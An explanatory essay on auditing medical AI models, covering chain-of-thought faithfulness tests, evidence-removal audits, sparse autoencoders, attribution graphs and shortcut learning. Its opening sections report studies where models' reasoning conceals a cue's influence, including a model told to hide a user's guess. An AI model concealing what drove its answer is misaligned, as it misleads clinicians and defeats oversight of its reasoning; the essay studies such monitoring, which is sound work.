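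*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes the procedure. Researchers record the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a cue, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours another option. They keep only the questions on which the model switches to the cued option, and check whether its reasoning acknowledges the cue. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) lists other cues, including grading code that contains the answer and a message saying that the model has gained unauthorised access to the answer. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025), the reasoning passes only if it gives the cue as a reason for the answer, not if it merely mentions the cue.

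For clinical questions, *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) uses a second language model to judge whether the reasoning shows the cue influencing the answer or uses it only to check an answer already reached on clinical grounds. The judge must not count the cue as an influence if the reasoning works through the clinical evidence, arrives at the cued option and never refers to the cue. This is a fair reading of the text, but a rationale that conceals the cue's influence would look the same. Detecting the concealed influence requires a comparison with the model's answer to the original question, without the cue.

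Results vary widely for reasoning models, which write out a long working text before their final answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that reasoning was faithful 84.9% of the time for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and 56.9% of the time for OLMo-3-7B-Think, a smaller open model. Longer reasoning was not consistently more faithful, and OLMo's was typically about four times as long as GPT-OSS's. A rougher keyword search found acknowledgements of the cue in 93% of GPT-OSS-120B's working texts and in none of its final answers. All the models showed such a gap, though its size varied. A clinician whose software displays only the final answer would therefore miss most of these acknowledgements. Stronger models released since then may have different rates.

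*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a small model that had to choose a diagnosis code. Without a cue, it never produced the correct code in 20 attempts at each of three settings. The researchers then supplied the correct code as the user's guess and told the model to conceal it. In the most extreme samples, the model referred to the user between 9 and 25 times in its working text and repeatedly used the guess to settle doubts. A doctor who saw only the correct code would not know that it came from the user. Other samples referred to the guess much less often, so the example does not show how common this behavior is.

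*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* disputes the usual interpretation of the cue test, arguing that a rationale can be faithful without mentioning the cue. The argument has some merit, because any readable rationale leaves out most of what influenced an answer, and an incomplete account can still be accurate about what it includes. But leaving out the influence of the doctor's own guess defeats the purpose of asking for a second opinion. A good result on the test is also limited evidence of faithfulness, since a rationale that mentions a professor's hint may still omit the model's reliance on the patient's age.

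### Removing findings from a case

In *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, Liao, Deng and Ren (2026) ignore the model's rationale and test how its preferred diagnosis depends on the findings in the case. They split each case into separate findings, including negative ones such as "no chest pain", and give the model different combinations of them with the same list of possible diagnoses. Eight findings give 256 combinations. Removing "no chest pain" withholds that information without telling the model that the patient has chest pain.

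The model answers with the letter of a diagnosis, and the researchers read off the probability it gives to each letter. They score its preference for a diagnosis as a margin:

margin = log(probability of the diagnosis) − log(probability of its strongest rival)

If the model gives heart failure a probability of 60% and the next most likely diagnosis, pneumonia, 20%, the margin for heart failure is log(60/20) = log 3, or about 1.1. A negative margin means the model gives another diagnosis a higher probability. The margin only compares the model's probabilities, which may not be well calibrated.

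To see how two findings work together, the researchers calculate their interaction:

interaction = margin with both − margin with A only − margin with B only + margin with neither

In an invented example, the margin for heart failure is 0 with neither finding, 1.0 with only a high BNP, 0.8 with only an enlarged heart and 1.5 with both. The interaction is 1.5 − 1.0 − 0.8 + 0 = −0.3. Both findings are signs of a strained heart, so the second adds less once the first is known, and the negative interaction is not a fault in the model. For three findings, the formula also removes the effects of each pair.

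The audit covered five open models with 4 to 8 billion weights, four of them adapted for medicine, and 900 cases from three datasets. On DDXPlus, the dataset with the most structured cases, two legitimate sources accounted for 86.6% to 89.6% of the total strength of the interactions, depending on the model. These were findings that supported the diagnosis as they should and conflicting evidence for competing diagnoses. Findings whose absence wrongly raised support for a diagnosis accounted for 1.2% to 3.0%.

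Five medical reviewers then judged 130 of the strongest interactions without knowing which model they came from. They found 111 valid, 8 questionable and 11 invalid. In some of the invalid ones, a patient's lack of recent travel raised support for an asthma attack or for Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease. In others, information about the skin supported a diagnosis of inguinal hernia. The sample deliberately included many suspicious interactions, so 11 in 130 is not an estimate of how often models misuse evidence.

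None of the 11 faults appeared when the researchers tested findings one at a time, and only four appeared when they tested findings in pairs. The reviewers drew their sample from an analysis that tested up to three findings together, so that analysis was certain to include all 11, but it is still informative that the simpler tests missed most of them. A list that gives each finding a single number could hide the same faults.

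A strange interaction doesn't always affect the diagnosis. When Liao and colleagues removed the skin findings from a hernia case, the model's preference for hernia grew stronger. By contrast, removing a family history of myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles, cut one model's margin for that disease by 9.5. Its probability relative to its strongest rival fell more than 10,000-fold, although it remained the top diagnosis. In another model, removing the family history changed the top diagnosis. Family history is relevant to this disease, but a doctor would hardly give it so much weight. The researchers suspect that the models were responding to the disease's name in the text.

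The audit tests behaviour on multiple-choice questions and does not reveal how a model computes its answer. The models tested are also small by current standards. But the method doesn't depend on whether a model reports its reasons accurately, and it requires only the probabilities the model assigns to the answers.

### Whether consistent reasoning goes with correct diagnoses

A doctor might take it as a sign of reliability if a model reasons similarly about similar patients, or if two models reason alike about the same patient. *Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (Patel, 2026) tested for such consistency in 750 written rationales from five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model diagnosed 50 difficult published cases under three sets of instructions. GPT-5.4 then turned every rationale into a graph whose points are findings and diagnoses, and whose links show which findings support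 or count against which diagnoses. Patel, a physician, checked 30 graphs and found 98.4% of the links correct.

Similarity between graphs runs from 0 to 1. When two models both diagnosed a case correctly, their graphs had an average similarity of 0.488, and when both were wrong it was 0.484, a difference that chance could explain. Models also reasoned no more consistently about related cases than about unrelated ones, with an average similarity of 0.475 for pairs of cases from the same clinical group and 0.472 for pairs from different groups.

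However, the score barely measures similarity in clinical content. Graphs with randomly shuffled labels still scored 0.466, and shared findings and diagnoses contributed only about 0.3% of the typical score. The rest came mostly from the general shape of the graphs, which tends to be similar whatever the disease. Correct rationales might therefore have more in common than the score shows, so Patel presents the result as a failure to detect consistent reasoning, not as proof that there is none. The result still gives doctors a reason not to treat a familiar-looking pattern of reasoning as confirmation of a diagnosis.

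### Conclusions that follow from wrong findings

Consistency within a single report is easier to check. An AI-written radiology report usually has a findings section, which describes the image, and an impression, which gives the diagnosis. In *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) check whether the impression follows from the findings. A language model translates the findings into a list of yes-or-no statements and treats anything the report doesn't mention as absent. A program called a solver combines the list with medical rules that clinicians have reviewed. For each diagnosis in the impression, the solver checks whether the findings and rules could all be true while the diagnosis is false. If they couldn't, the diagnosis follows from them.

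For each of the seven models, between 95.6% and 99.4% of the stated diagnoses followed from its own findings. Qwen3-VL-8B had the highest figure, but it also left out about 13% of the diagnoses that its findings implied.

The solver checks the impression against the model's written findings, not against the X-ray. Suppose the X-ray shows a sharp angle between the diaphragm and the ribs, but the model describes it as blunted, a sign of fluid around the lung (pleural effusion). If the impression lists pleural effusion, the solver would approve it because it follows from that finding under the rules, even though the patient has no effusion. Singh and colleagues state that the check depends on accurate findings, and leave it to the radiologist to confirm them. They also assume that the translation and the rules are correct.

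Their results on X-rays with known labels show that logically consistent reports can still be inaccurate. After the solver removed unsupported diagnoses from the reports of MedGemma-27B, a medical model, precision (the share of stated diagnoses that are right) rose by 17.8 percentage points on one dataset but by only 0.2 points on another. On the second dataset, sensitivity also fell by 6 points because the solver removed some correct diagnoses.

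Dividing the work this way could still help a radiologist, who can compare a described finding with the image in seconds. But a report can pass both checks and still be unfaithful, because the model may have diagnosed the effusion from some other feature of the image and then written findings to match. Showing that this happened would require tracing the steps inside the model.

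## Inspecting the inside of a model

To trace how a model reaches a diagnosis, researchers record its activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. Unlike the model's weights, activations differ from patient to patient. The network computes them layer by layer, so activations that correspond to "fluid around the lung" may be present in a middle layer before the model starts writing its report.

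Individual activations are hard to interpret. Each activation comes from one neuron, and a network handles more concepts than it has neurons, so most neurons respond to several unrelated things. If one neuron responds to pacemakers, fluid around the left lung and overexposure in X-rays, a developer who sees it active can't tell which of the three it is responding to.

### Splitting activations into features

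A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that converts activations into a much longer list of numbers, or features, of which only a few are active at a time. The hope is that each feature will respond to a single concept. Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025), in *MedSAE*, built one for MedCLIP, a model trained on chest X-rays and their reports. MedCLIP's image network sums up each X-ray in 512 numbers. The autoencoder converts these into 8,192 features, then uses the features to rebuild the original 512 numbers. Its training minimises

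L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where x is the original list of activations and x̂ is the rebuilt one. The first term adds up the squared differences between them, so it penalises lost information. The list of features is z, and ‖z‖₁ is the sum of their sizes, so the second term penalises activating many features or activating them strongly. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms. In an invented example with λ = 0.1, three features of size 1 leave an error of 0.5, for a total of 0.8. Three more features reduce the error to 0.4 but raise the total to 1.0, so training would favour the shorter description.

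About 0.2% of MedSAE's features (roughly 16) were active for a typical X-ray, and the rebuilt numbers kept 98% of the variation in the originals. But the formula doesn't reward features for being meaningful to a doctor. Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) treat these names as hypotheses that still need testing.

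### Tracing one answer

A list of active features doesn't show which of them led to the answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced which features led to the answers of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024.

1. Train a relative of the sparse autoencoder, with 30 million features, to do the work of the model's neurons. This produces a replacement model with more readable parts.
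2. For one prompt, calculate how strongly each active feature raises or lowers later features and the next word. The result is an attribution graph, with features as points and their influences as arrows.
3. Remove the weak points and arrows, and group features with similar meanings by hand.
4. Suppress a group of features in Claude itself, and see whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

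The last step matters because the graph describes the replacement model, which reproduces Claude only approximately. The graph includes "error nodes" for the mismatch, which nobody can interpret. In one test, Claude named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. When the researchers suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. They suppressed the features by pushing them to a negative multiple of their original value, which is a stronger change than switching them off.

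### The preeclampsia case

One of the medical prompts describes a 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant and has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98 and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. Claude had to name one other symptom to ask about. Its most likely answers were visual disturbances and proteinuria (protein in the urine). Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy disorder involving high blood pressure.

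The word "preeclampsia" does not appear in the prompt, but features that normally respond to the word, or to discussions of the disease, were active. Pregnancy contributed most to their activation, followed by blood pressure, with smaller contributions from the pain, the headache and the liver results. Features for disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts, which can also cause pain in the upper right abdomen, were active too. The preeclampsia features activated features for other signs of the disease, including the two likely answers.

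When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the features for those signs became inactive too. Claude then became most likely to ask about decreased appetite, a common symptom of an inflamed gallbladder. This is good evidence that the preeclampsia features helped cause the original answer.

After that answer, Claude wrote a rationale that named preeclampsia and described visual disturbances as a warning sign. In this case the rationale agreed with the graph. The graph also showed the competing diagnosis and the relative influence of each finding, which the rationale did not mention.

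In another, less clear case, a 45-year-old man had had worsening fatigue and shortness of breath for a month, and his ankles swelled by evening. Claude suggested asking about chest pain. Features for heart failure were active, and the swollen ankles and shortness of breath understandably contributed to them. Features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden blockage of blood flow to the heart, also made Claude more likely to suggest "chest pain", but each of the man's symptoms contributed at most weakly to those features.

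Asking about chest pain is useful because it helps distinguish acute coronary syndrome from heart failure. Lindsey and colleagues could not tell from the graph whether the model had chosen the question for that reason, or whether the danger of acute coronary syndrome had influenced the choice. Claude's written rationale gave both reasons, and a reader would have found it complete and sensible.

Lindsey and colleagues describe the preeclampsia prompt as a textbook case and warn that it does not show that anyone can trust a model's medical answers without a human expert. Their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. Even in those examples, the graphs capture a small fraction of what the model computes. They also found that the model seems to use many rules of thumb in parallel, some less clinically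 sound than others.

### What the graph would tell a clinician

An obstetrician who could see the preeclampsia graph at the woman's bedside would learn that Claude's question depended on preeclampsia, and that pregnancy and blood pressure contributed most. This would help with a reasoning review because the evidence comes from the model's computation and an experiment on it, unlike a written rationale, which is only more output from the same model.

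The graph does little to help a clinician check the diagnosis. Claude received only the text "162/98", so the graph would look the same if a cuff too small for the woman's arm had produced a falsely high reading. It also can't show whether she has preeclampsia, because a woman with an inflamed gallbladder and long-standing high blood pressure could fit the same description. To find out, the obstetrician would measure her blood pressure again, test her urine for protein and ask about her vision. Claude's two likely answers already point to the urine test and the question about vision, and the doctor can act on them without the graph.

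The large influence of pregnancy isn't necessarily a fault, since preeclampsia occurs only during pregnancy or soon after it. But Claude might suspect preeclampsia in any pregnant woman with abdominal pain, and one graph can't show whether it would. A developer could test this without looking inside the model by lowering the blood pressure in the prompt and running the model again, much as Liao and colleagues removed findings from their cases.

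Time is another obstacle. A trained researcher usually needs an hour or two to understand a graph as a whole, and longer to test it by suppressing features. The obstetrician has to decide on treatment before then. Graphs like this are therefore better suited to developers, who can study a puzzling case for days.

### Clinical concepts inside medical models

Other research groups have looked for medical features in X-ray models and language models. In the four studies below, published in 2025 and 2026, no clinician used the features to make or check a diagnosis. The studies differ mainly in how the researchers named the features and whether they tested what the features do.

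MedSAE used MedGemma, a medical AI model from Google, to name the features. The researchers showed it 30 X-rays that activated a feature and asked what concept they shared. They then gave MedGemma the name and a mixture of X-rays that did and did not activate the feature, and asked which ones matched. Guessing would be right half the time. MedGemma was right at least 70% of the time for 21 distinct names, and 82% of the time for the best one. The original MedCLIP numbers yielded only two names that reached 70%, but there were 8,192 features and only 512 MedCLIP numbers, so there were 16 times as many chances to find one among the features. The share of features with accurate names was also higher, which is better evidence that the autoencoder helped.

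MedGemma both proposed the names and checked them, so if it misunderstood a feature when naming it, it could have made the same mistake when checking the name. Renzulli and colleagues call for medical experts to validate the names. They did not suppress any features, so the study does not show whether a diagnosis depends on them. One of the 21 names is "Cardiac device placement and associated pulmonary edema". A developer worried about the pacemaker shortcut would need to know whether that feature responds to the device, to the fluid in the lungs that often accompanies heart failure, or only to both together.

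In *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) avoided machine-made names by using the diagnosis codes that trained coders had assigned to 8,617 hospital discharge summaries. They grouped the codes into 17 broad categories, such as diseases of the circulatory system, and looked for features that were more active for one category than for the rest. They found such features in all 11 open language models they studied. The best single feature in a model separated its category from the others with an average AUROC of up to 0.92 in one family of models and 0.90 in the other. Billing codes are an imperfect standard, as the Michigan COPD labels showed, but coders assign them independently of any AI model.

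They also tested whether the models use these concepts. For each category, they combined the relevant features into a direction (a pattern of changes to the activations) and added it while the model chose among the 17 categories. Adding the direction for the correct category raised the probability of the correct answer by 4 to 8 percentage points in the five Qwen models. In the six Gemma models the gain was at most 2 points, and for two of them the confidence interval included zero. Random directions of the same strength generally had less effect. When three of the models wrote diagnoses in their own words, adding the correct direction produced one or two more correct diagnoses per 100 cases. But the researchers already knew the correct category, while a hospital would have to guess it, for instance from the patient's department, and adding the wrong direction made the diagnoses worse.

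This is the only one of the four studies in which clinical raters evaluated a model's answers. A senior orthopaedic resident and a junior medical student compared pairs of answers to questions about muscles, bones and joints, without knowing how the researchers had prompted the model. The researchers predicted that the raters would prefer the answer during which the relevant concept had been more active in the model. This prediction was right for 55.7% of all pairs, which could be chance, and for 76% of the quarter of pairs with the largest difference in activity. The raters saw only the text, and they could prefer an answer without finding it correct. The results suggest that concept activity is a signal worth studying, but they don't show that clinicians could use it.

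### Using features to correct a fault

A stronger reason to look inside a model is to find a fault and repair it. One such fault is changing an answer when someone rewords the question. A model might deny that an X-ray shows a pneumothorax but agree that it shows a collapsed lung, although the two terms mean the same. In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested nine models on 26,850 questions about chest X-rays and 92,856 rewordings, and found rates of such flips from 3% to 37%. They then examined 158 flips in a small version of MedGemma and found one feature related to how a question was framed. Removing its contribution undid 45% of the shift between yes and no on average, but completely reversed only 15% of the flips, so most flips had other causes as well.

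Holding that feature at a fixed level while the model was in use cut the flip rate by 31% and lowered accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. However, language models rather than clinicians checked that the rewordings kept their meaning. Fewer flips also don't always mean a better model, because a model can be very consistent while largely ignoring the X-ray. On one set of questions, a larger MedGemma flipped half as often as the small one (9.4% against 18.2%), but it gave the same answer 85% of the time when a blank image replaced the X-ray, compared with 66% for the small one.

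Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, tried to prevent shortcuts during training. Their models read discharge notes from intensive care and predicted whether the patient would die within 30 days of leaving hospital. Such a model can learn from the layout of the notes, such as line breaks and list markers, instead of the patient's condition. A language model labelled each feature three times, and the researchers suppressed only those that it labelled every time as artifacts unrelated to mortality. They subtracted these features from the activations while they trained the later layers:

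new activations = old activations − Σ zⱼdⱼ

where zⱼ is how active an artifact feature is and dⱼ is the pattern it adds to the activations. Everything else passes through unchanged, including information the autoencoder failed to capture.

In one version, this raised the AUROC from 0.832 to 0.858. Deleting the artifacts from the text before training gave 0.855 in that version, so most of the benefit was available without looking inside the model. Deletion did less well in other versions. The AUROC rose significantly in four of the eight main comparisons with ordinary training.

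The method also lists the concepts that raised or lowered each prediction. In the main results, those that raised the predicted risk most include palliative care and a flare-up of COPD, which make sense. But a longer list in the appendix begins with a "soft" abdomen, which scored higher than either. Doctors usually record a soft abdomen as a reassuring finding. The feature may reflect how doctors write notes, or its label may be wrong. A clinician reviewing the list would probably have questioned this feature, but Mu and Chen report no such review. They describe the method as research that is not ready for clinical use, and say that clinicians still need to check the labels. All their notes came from one institution.

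### Reasons to doubt a readable feature

A convincing name for a feature is weak evidence, on its own, that the feature reflects something the model learned. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment in which features from networks with random weights received interpretability scores similar to those from trained networks in several settings. The experiment resembles the test that Guided Backpropagation failed. MedSAE's control, which shuffled the names among the features, showed that the names fitted better than chance. It did not show that the features depended on what MedCLIP had learned.

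A feature's name can also be incomplete. A feature named for pneumonia might stay inactive in some pneumonia patients because a more specialised feature, such as one for pneumonia with a cavity, activates instead. A developer who sees that the pneumonia feature is inactive could wrongly conclude that the model missed the pneumonia. Autoencoders trained from different random starting points may also find different features. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked for this in one model by training a new autoencoder, which recovered similar directions for all 17 categories.

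Changing a model's answer by altering its activations is better evidence of how it works, but doesn't prove that it normally works that way. Lamsiyah and colleagues give an example in which researchers changed activations along a direction with two parts. The first part tracked a concept but had no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but was normally dormant. The change carried the signal from the first part to the second, altering the answer through a route the model had not been using. Conversely, suppressing a feature that the model relies on can make no difference because another route takes over.

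The survey therefore grades evidence by the claim it is supposed to support. For a claim about how a model works, a targeted change that has the predicted effect counts as moderate evidence. Stronger evidence also requires tests of alternative routes and of meaningful changes to the input. By that standard, the preeclampsia experiment is moderate evidence about how the model handles one prompt.

Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method could easily miss an important part of a model's computation. A graph that shows no fault is therefore only weak evidence that the model has none, and a hospital could not rely on it to establish that the model is safe.

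### Auditing claims about model internals

Two peer-reviewed studies gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study found that both were partly right but could not be compared because their methods differed. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, June 2026) uses this episode to argue that claims about model internals need audits of their own. It proposes a public platform for work that rarely fits into a paper, such as replications, negative results and criticism of a single chart. Experts would turn the lessons from this work into guidelines. The platform would also record which claims depend on which evidence, so that reviewers who find a flaw in one experiment can see which other claims it affects.

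In one invented example, researchers study a model that labels short patient descriptions as urgent if they suggest a heart attack. They claim to have found the components that do the reasoning. If they were right, developers could adjust only those components when guidelines change, for instance to cover unusual symptoms in women or people with diabetes.

The study uses activation patching. The researchers run the model on a description that includes chest pressure and pain spreading to the arm, then on a version with those symptoms replaced by different ones. They copy one component's activations from the first run into the second and measure how far the model's answer moves back toward "urgent".

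The auditors first define the behaviour they are examining and obtain the exact model, code and test cases. They read the altered descriptions to check that they are realistic, confirm that the changes reduce correct "urgent" labels, and reproduce the main results on new cases. The study passes these checks, but the auditors notice that it measured success only by the probability of "urgent". They recalculate the results with the difference in log probability between "urgent" and "non-urgent", the same kind of margin that Liao and colleagues used. The choice matters because a language model spreads its probability over many possible words, not just the two labels, as these invented numbers show.

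| | Urgent | Non-urgent | Other words | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered description | 20% | 20% | 60% | 0 |
| After patching component A | 30% | 30% | 40% | 0 |
| After patching component B | 30% | 40% | 30% | −0.29 |

Both components raise the probability of "urgent" by 10 points, so they would look equally important in the original study. But component A doesn't affect the choice between the labels, and component B shifts it towards "non-urgent". In the paper's example, several components thought to be important have almost no effect on the difference between the labels, or a negative one. The auditors reject the central claim, and the researchers have to repeat the study with a better measure before anyone relies on it for clinical decisions.

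The example is a good reason to check the measure as well as the code, since a replication that used the same measure would have repeated the mistake. Some researchers think the field is too young for standards, but Lan and colleagues answer that guidelines can start as drafts and change as methods improve. They also say that passing an audit doesn't guarantee that a study is reliable. The audit would require the same specialist skills as the research, and it would check only the claim about the components. Even a correct claim would not show how many heart attacks the model misses. Auditors can find that out only by testing the model on many patients whose diagnoses they know.

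## Auditing a model across many patients

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that detects hip fractures on X-rays. It was wrong in 2.5% of cases overall, but in 50% of cases where the bones or joints were abnormal, for instance from Paget's disease, which deforms bone. Auditors found this pattern only by reviewing the errors together, noticing how many involved abnormal bones, and labelling every abnormal hip in the dataset to calculate the error rate.

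Abnormal hips can have made up at most 5% of the cases, because otherwise the system's errors on them alone would have exceeded its total errors. The overall figure looked so good because so few of the hips were abnormal. At a bone clinic where 20% of hips were abnormal, the same system would be wrong at least 10% of the time.

Comparing subgroups can also expose a shortcut without any explanation from the model. Another example in the paper is a model that detects a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by putting a drain into the chest. Its AUROC was 0.87 on all X-rays, 0.94 on those with a drain and 0.77 on those without. The model had partly learned to recognise the treatment, so it did worst on untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

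Performance differs between hospitals too. A system for detecting diabetic eye disease had a specificity of 92.2% on the best of ten outside datasets and 73.3% on the worst two. Of every 100 patients who didn't need a referral, it would refer about 8 in the best dataset and 27 in the worst two.

A hospital also has to keep checking after it starts using a system, because its patients, scanners and procedures change. This is harder than testing before use, since nobody routinely establishes every patient's true diagnosis, and auditors may have to rely on weaker evidence such as reports of harm and complaints from users. Chance variation also makes changes in the error rate harder to detect. If a hospital runs 1,000 X-rays a month through a system with a 2.5% error rate, it should expect an average of 25 errors a month, but chance alone could easily produce anywhere from about 15 to 35.

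### The steps of a medical algorithmic audit

Liu and colleagues adapted their procedure from a general framework for internal audits of AI. It has five steps.

1. **Scoping.** The auditors write down what the system is for, who will use it and what benefit the hospital expects. They also name any outcomes so serious that they should never happen.
2. **Mapping.** They trace the path from the patient's data to the treatment, list what could go wrong along the way, and rank the risks.
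3. **Collecting material.** They gather test cases, earlier evaluations, a description of the training data, any heatmaps, and access to the model itself.
4. **Testing.** They review known errors, compare subgroups and try inputs that they expect to cause trouble.
5. **Reflection.** They decide what to do about the faults, write a report and plan the next audit.

To rank a risk, auditors combine scores for how severe it is, how often it is likely to occur and how easily someone would catch it. The hip audit scored severity from 1 (no injury) to 4 (possible injury or death), and frequency from 1 (at most once in six months) to 4 (several times a day). It left out the third score because the existing workflow could not easily catch most of the errors, so nearly every risk would have scored the same. The totals only rank the risks, and Liu and colleagues warn against assuming the system is safe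 below any particular total.

The auditors start testing by looking for features that many of the system's errors share and for surprising errors, such as an obvious fracture that the hip system missed. Heatmaps can suggest what to investigate, but according to the paper, such tools are not powerful enough to assess a risk on their own. The auditors then compare subgroups, some chosen in advance (by age, sex or scanner, for example) and some chosen after examining the errors. Anyone who compares 20 subgroups at the usual 5% significance level should expect one false alarm, so a suspicious result needs confirmation in a larger sample.

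Liu and colleagues also count a correct output as an error if the model clearly reached it by a flawed process, such as diagnosing heart failure from a pacemaker. Auditors who apply this rule need some evidence of how the model reached its output, such as an explanation.

Auditors rarely need to see the model's code or weights, which companies tend to keep secret. According to the paper, they get most of the benefit from submitting new cases and seeing the outputs. Seeing the training data is also a low priority, because a model can make almost no errors on that data and still do badly in a hospital.

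After an audit, a developer can retrain the model on more of the cases it gets wrong, or move the cut-off for a positive result. A hospital can have a person check certain results, stop using the system for a group of patients, or withdraw it. For the hip system, the auditors suggested excluding deformed hips if further monitoring confirmed the problem. That would prevent errors, but it could also leave those patients with slower or worse care than everyone else. A hospital can also set a minimum level of performance in advance and stop using the system immediately if it falls below that level. Staff then don't have to argue about the limit after a failure.

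The paper offers a procedure and examples but does not test whether hospitals that follow it harm fewer patients. It also leaves open who should do the work, since few clinicians have both the medical and technical skills needed.

### Shortcuts in COVID-19 models

In 2020, several teams reported models that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built similar models to find out what such models learn. Like the earlier teams, they took X-rays of patients with COVID-19 from an online collection, drawn largely from figures in scientific papers, and X-rays of patients without it from a single US hospital. A model could therefore identify which patients had the disease from any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the style of the letter marking the patient's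 left or right side.

The models did well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Models trained on the Spanish X-rays likewise did worse on X-rays from the original sources, even though their positive and negative training cases came from one region. DeGrave and colleagues checked other possible causes of the gap and found that simpler models did no better on outside data. The gap remained when they counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on it.

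Heatmaps then suggested what the models were using. Some highlighted the lungs, but many highlighted side markers, arrows, the edges of the image or the diaphragm. The researchers also trained a program to make X-rays of uninfected patients resemble those of infected patients. It made the lungs hazier, as a radiologist would expect, but often also changed the markers and the borders of the image.

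To confirm that the markers mattered, the researchers swapped them between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. The model's odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the uninfected patient and fell about 280-fold for the infected one. They made 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size for comparison, and almost none had as large an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image also raised the odds, because infected patients' shoulders tended to be there in the training data.

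The external test on Spanish X-rays measured how much performance the models lost, which no heatmap could have done, and it didn't require anyone to guess the cause beforehand. The heatmaps and redrawn images suggested possible causes to test in experiments. They also helped with a fault that an external test can miss. The difference in shoulder position existed in the Spanish data too, so a model could use it there and still appear to recognise the disease. If any of the remaining performance came from such shared shortcuts, less than half of the original performance came from signs of COVID-19, as the researchers conclude.

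A second team reports similar findings in *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021), based on 655 X-rays of patients with COVID-19 and 1,069 of patients with other kinds of pneumonia. The comparison images all dated from before COVID-19 emerged, so the two groups could again differ in more than the disease.

### Skin cancer programs and altered photographs

A heatmap can point to a side marker, which has a fixed place in the image, but not to a pink tint over a whole photograph. Someone who already suspects the lighting can test it, but someone who doesn't is unlikely to get the idea from a heatmap. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues say in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* that attempts to explain medical models often miss severe faults, including a strong dependence on shortcuts. They developed a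 method that doesn't require auditors to know in advance what they are looking for.

They applied it to five programs that tell melanoma from harmless lesions, two of which were smartphone apps. For each program, they trained a generator to turn a photograph into two realistic versions, one the program would classify as benign and one it would classify as malignant. The training encouraged the generator to change only features that moved the program's output in the intended direction. Two dermatologists then examined thousands of pairs without knowing which version was which. For each pair, they chose the version that looked more like melanoma and described the differences in their own words.

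The difference they noted most often was a darker lesion, which dermatologists also consider a warning sign. But the programs also responded to the skin around the lesion, including its hair, brown spots, texture and pinkness. Darker surrounding skin made malignant predictions more likely, especially for a program trained only on images of light skin. The altered photographs can't show whether that program was responding to skin tone or to lighting, but either could make it less reliable for patients with dark skin.

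The researchers checked one of these findings directly by using ordinary software to change the tint of 20,260 images. Making the images pinker shifted one program's predictions toward benign and another's toward malignant, as expected from the dermatologists' descriptions. A different lamp or camera setting could therefore change a program's prediction.

Test data were again needed to show how well the programs worked. All five did poorly on photographs from Stanford clinics, the only one of three datasets that none of them could have seen in training. The program that agreed most with the dermatologists about which version looked malignant was not the most accurate, so auditing the reasons alone could have led someone to choose a less accurate program.

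The method can find only features that a dermatologist can see and put into words. It also requires a copy of the model, and the developers of several other well-known skin programs declined to provide one.

### Stroke models with planted flaws

Nobody has a complete list of the faults in a real hospital model, so it is hard to say how many an audit has missed. Liu and Yang avoided this problem by planting faults themselves, including the reversed risk factors mentioned earlier. They trained four kinds of model on records from a large stroke trial, once to predict death within six months and once to predict death or dependency at six months, which gave eight models. They then made three flawed copies of each model, 24 in all.

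- In eight copies, they lowered the predicted risk for a subgroup, such as women who had lost half of their field of vision. A patient whose risk should have been 50% got 27%.
- In eight, they reversed the effect of a known risk factor, so that old age, for example, appeared to protect patients from dying.
- In the other eight, they added a sudden jump or drop in risk, such as a rise for every patient over 69.

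GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, audited each of the 32 models three times. It could run calculations and request a prediction for any imaginary patient, but it couldn't see the models' weights or any patient's record. Its instructions named the three kinds of problem to report but didn't mention planted flaws. A typical audit took 16 minutes.

It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the effective sample is 24 models, and the 95% confidence interval is 80% to 99%. The one flaw it missed was the smallest of the reversals, which was in the effect of a visuospatial disorder (difficulty perceiving where things are) on the risk of death.

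A script that Liu and Yang wrote for the purpose found all 24. They knew which flaws to look for and gave the script a list of established risk factors, while GPT-6 Astra had to rely on its own medical knowledge and choose its own search method. However, the test doesn't show whether GPT-6 Astra would find a kind of flaw that the instructions hadn't named. That ability would be more useful to a hospital, since it can write a script for the flaws it already expects.

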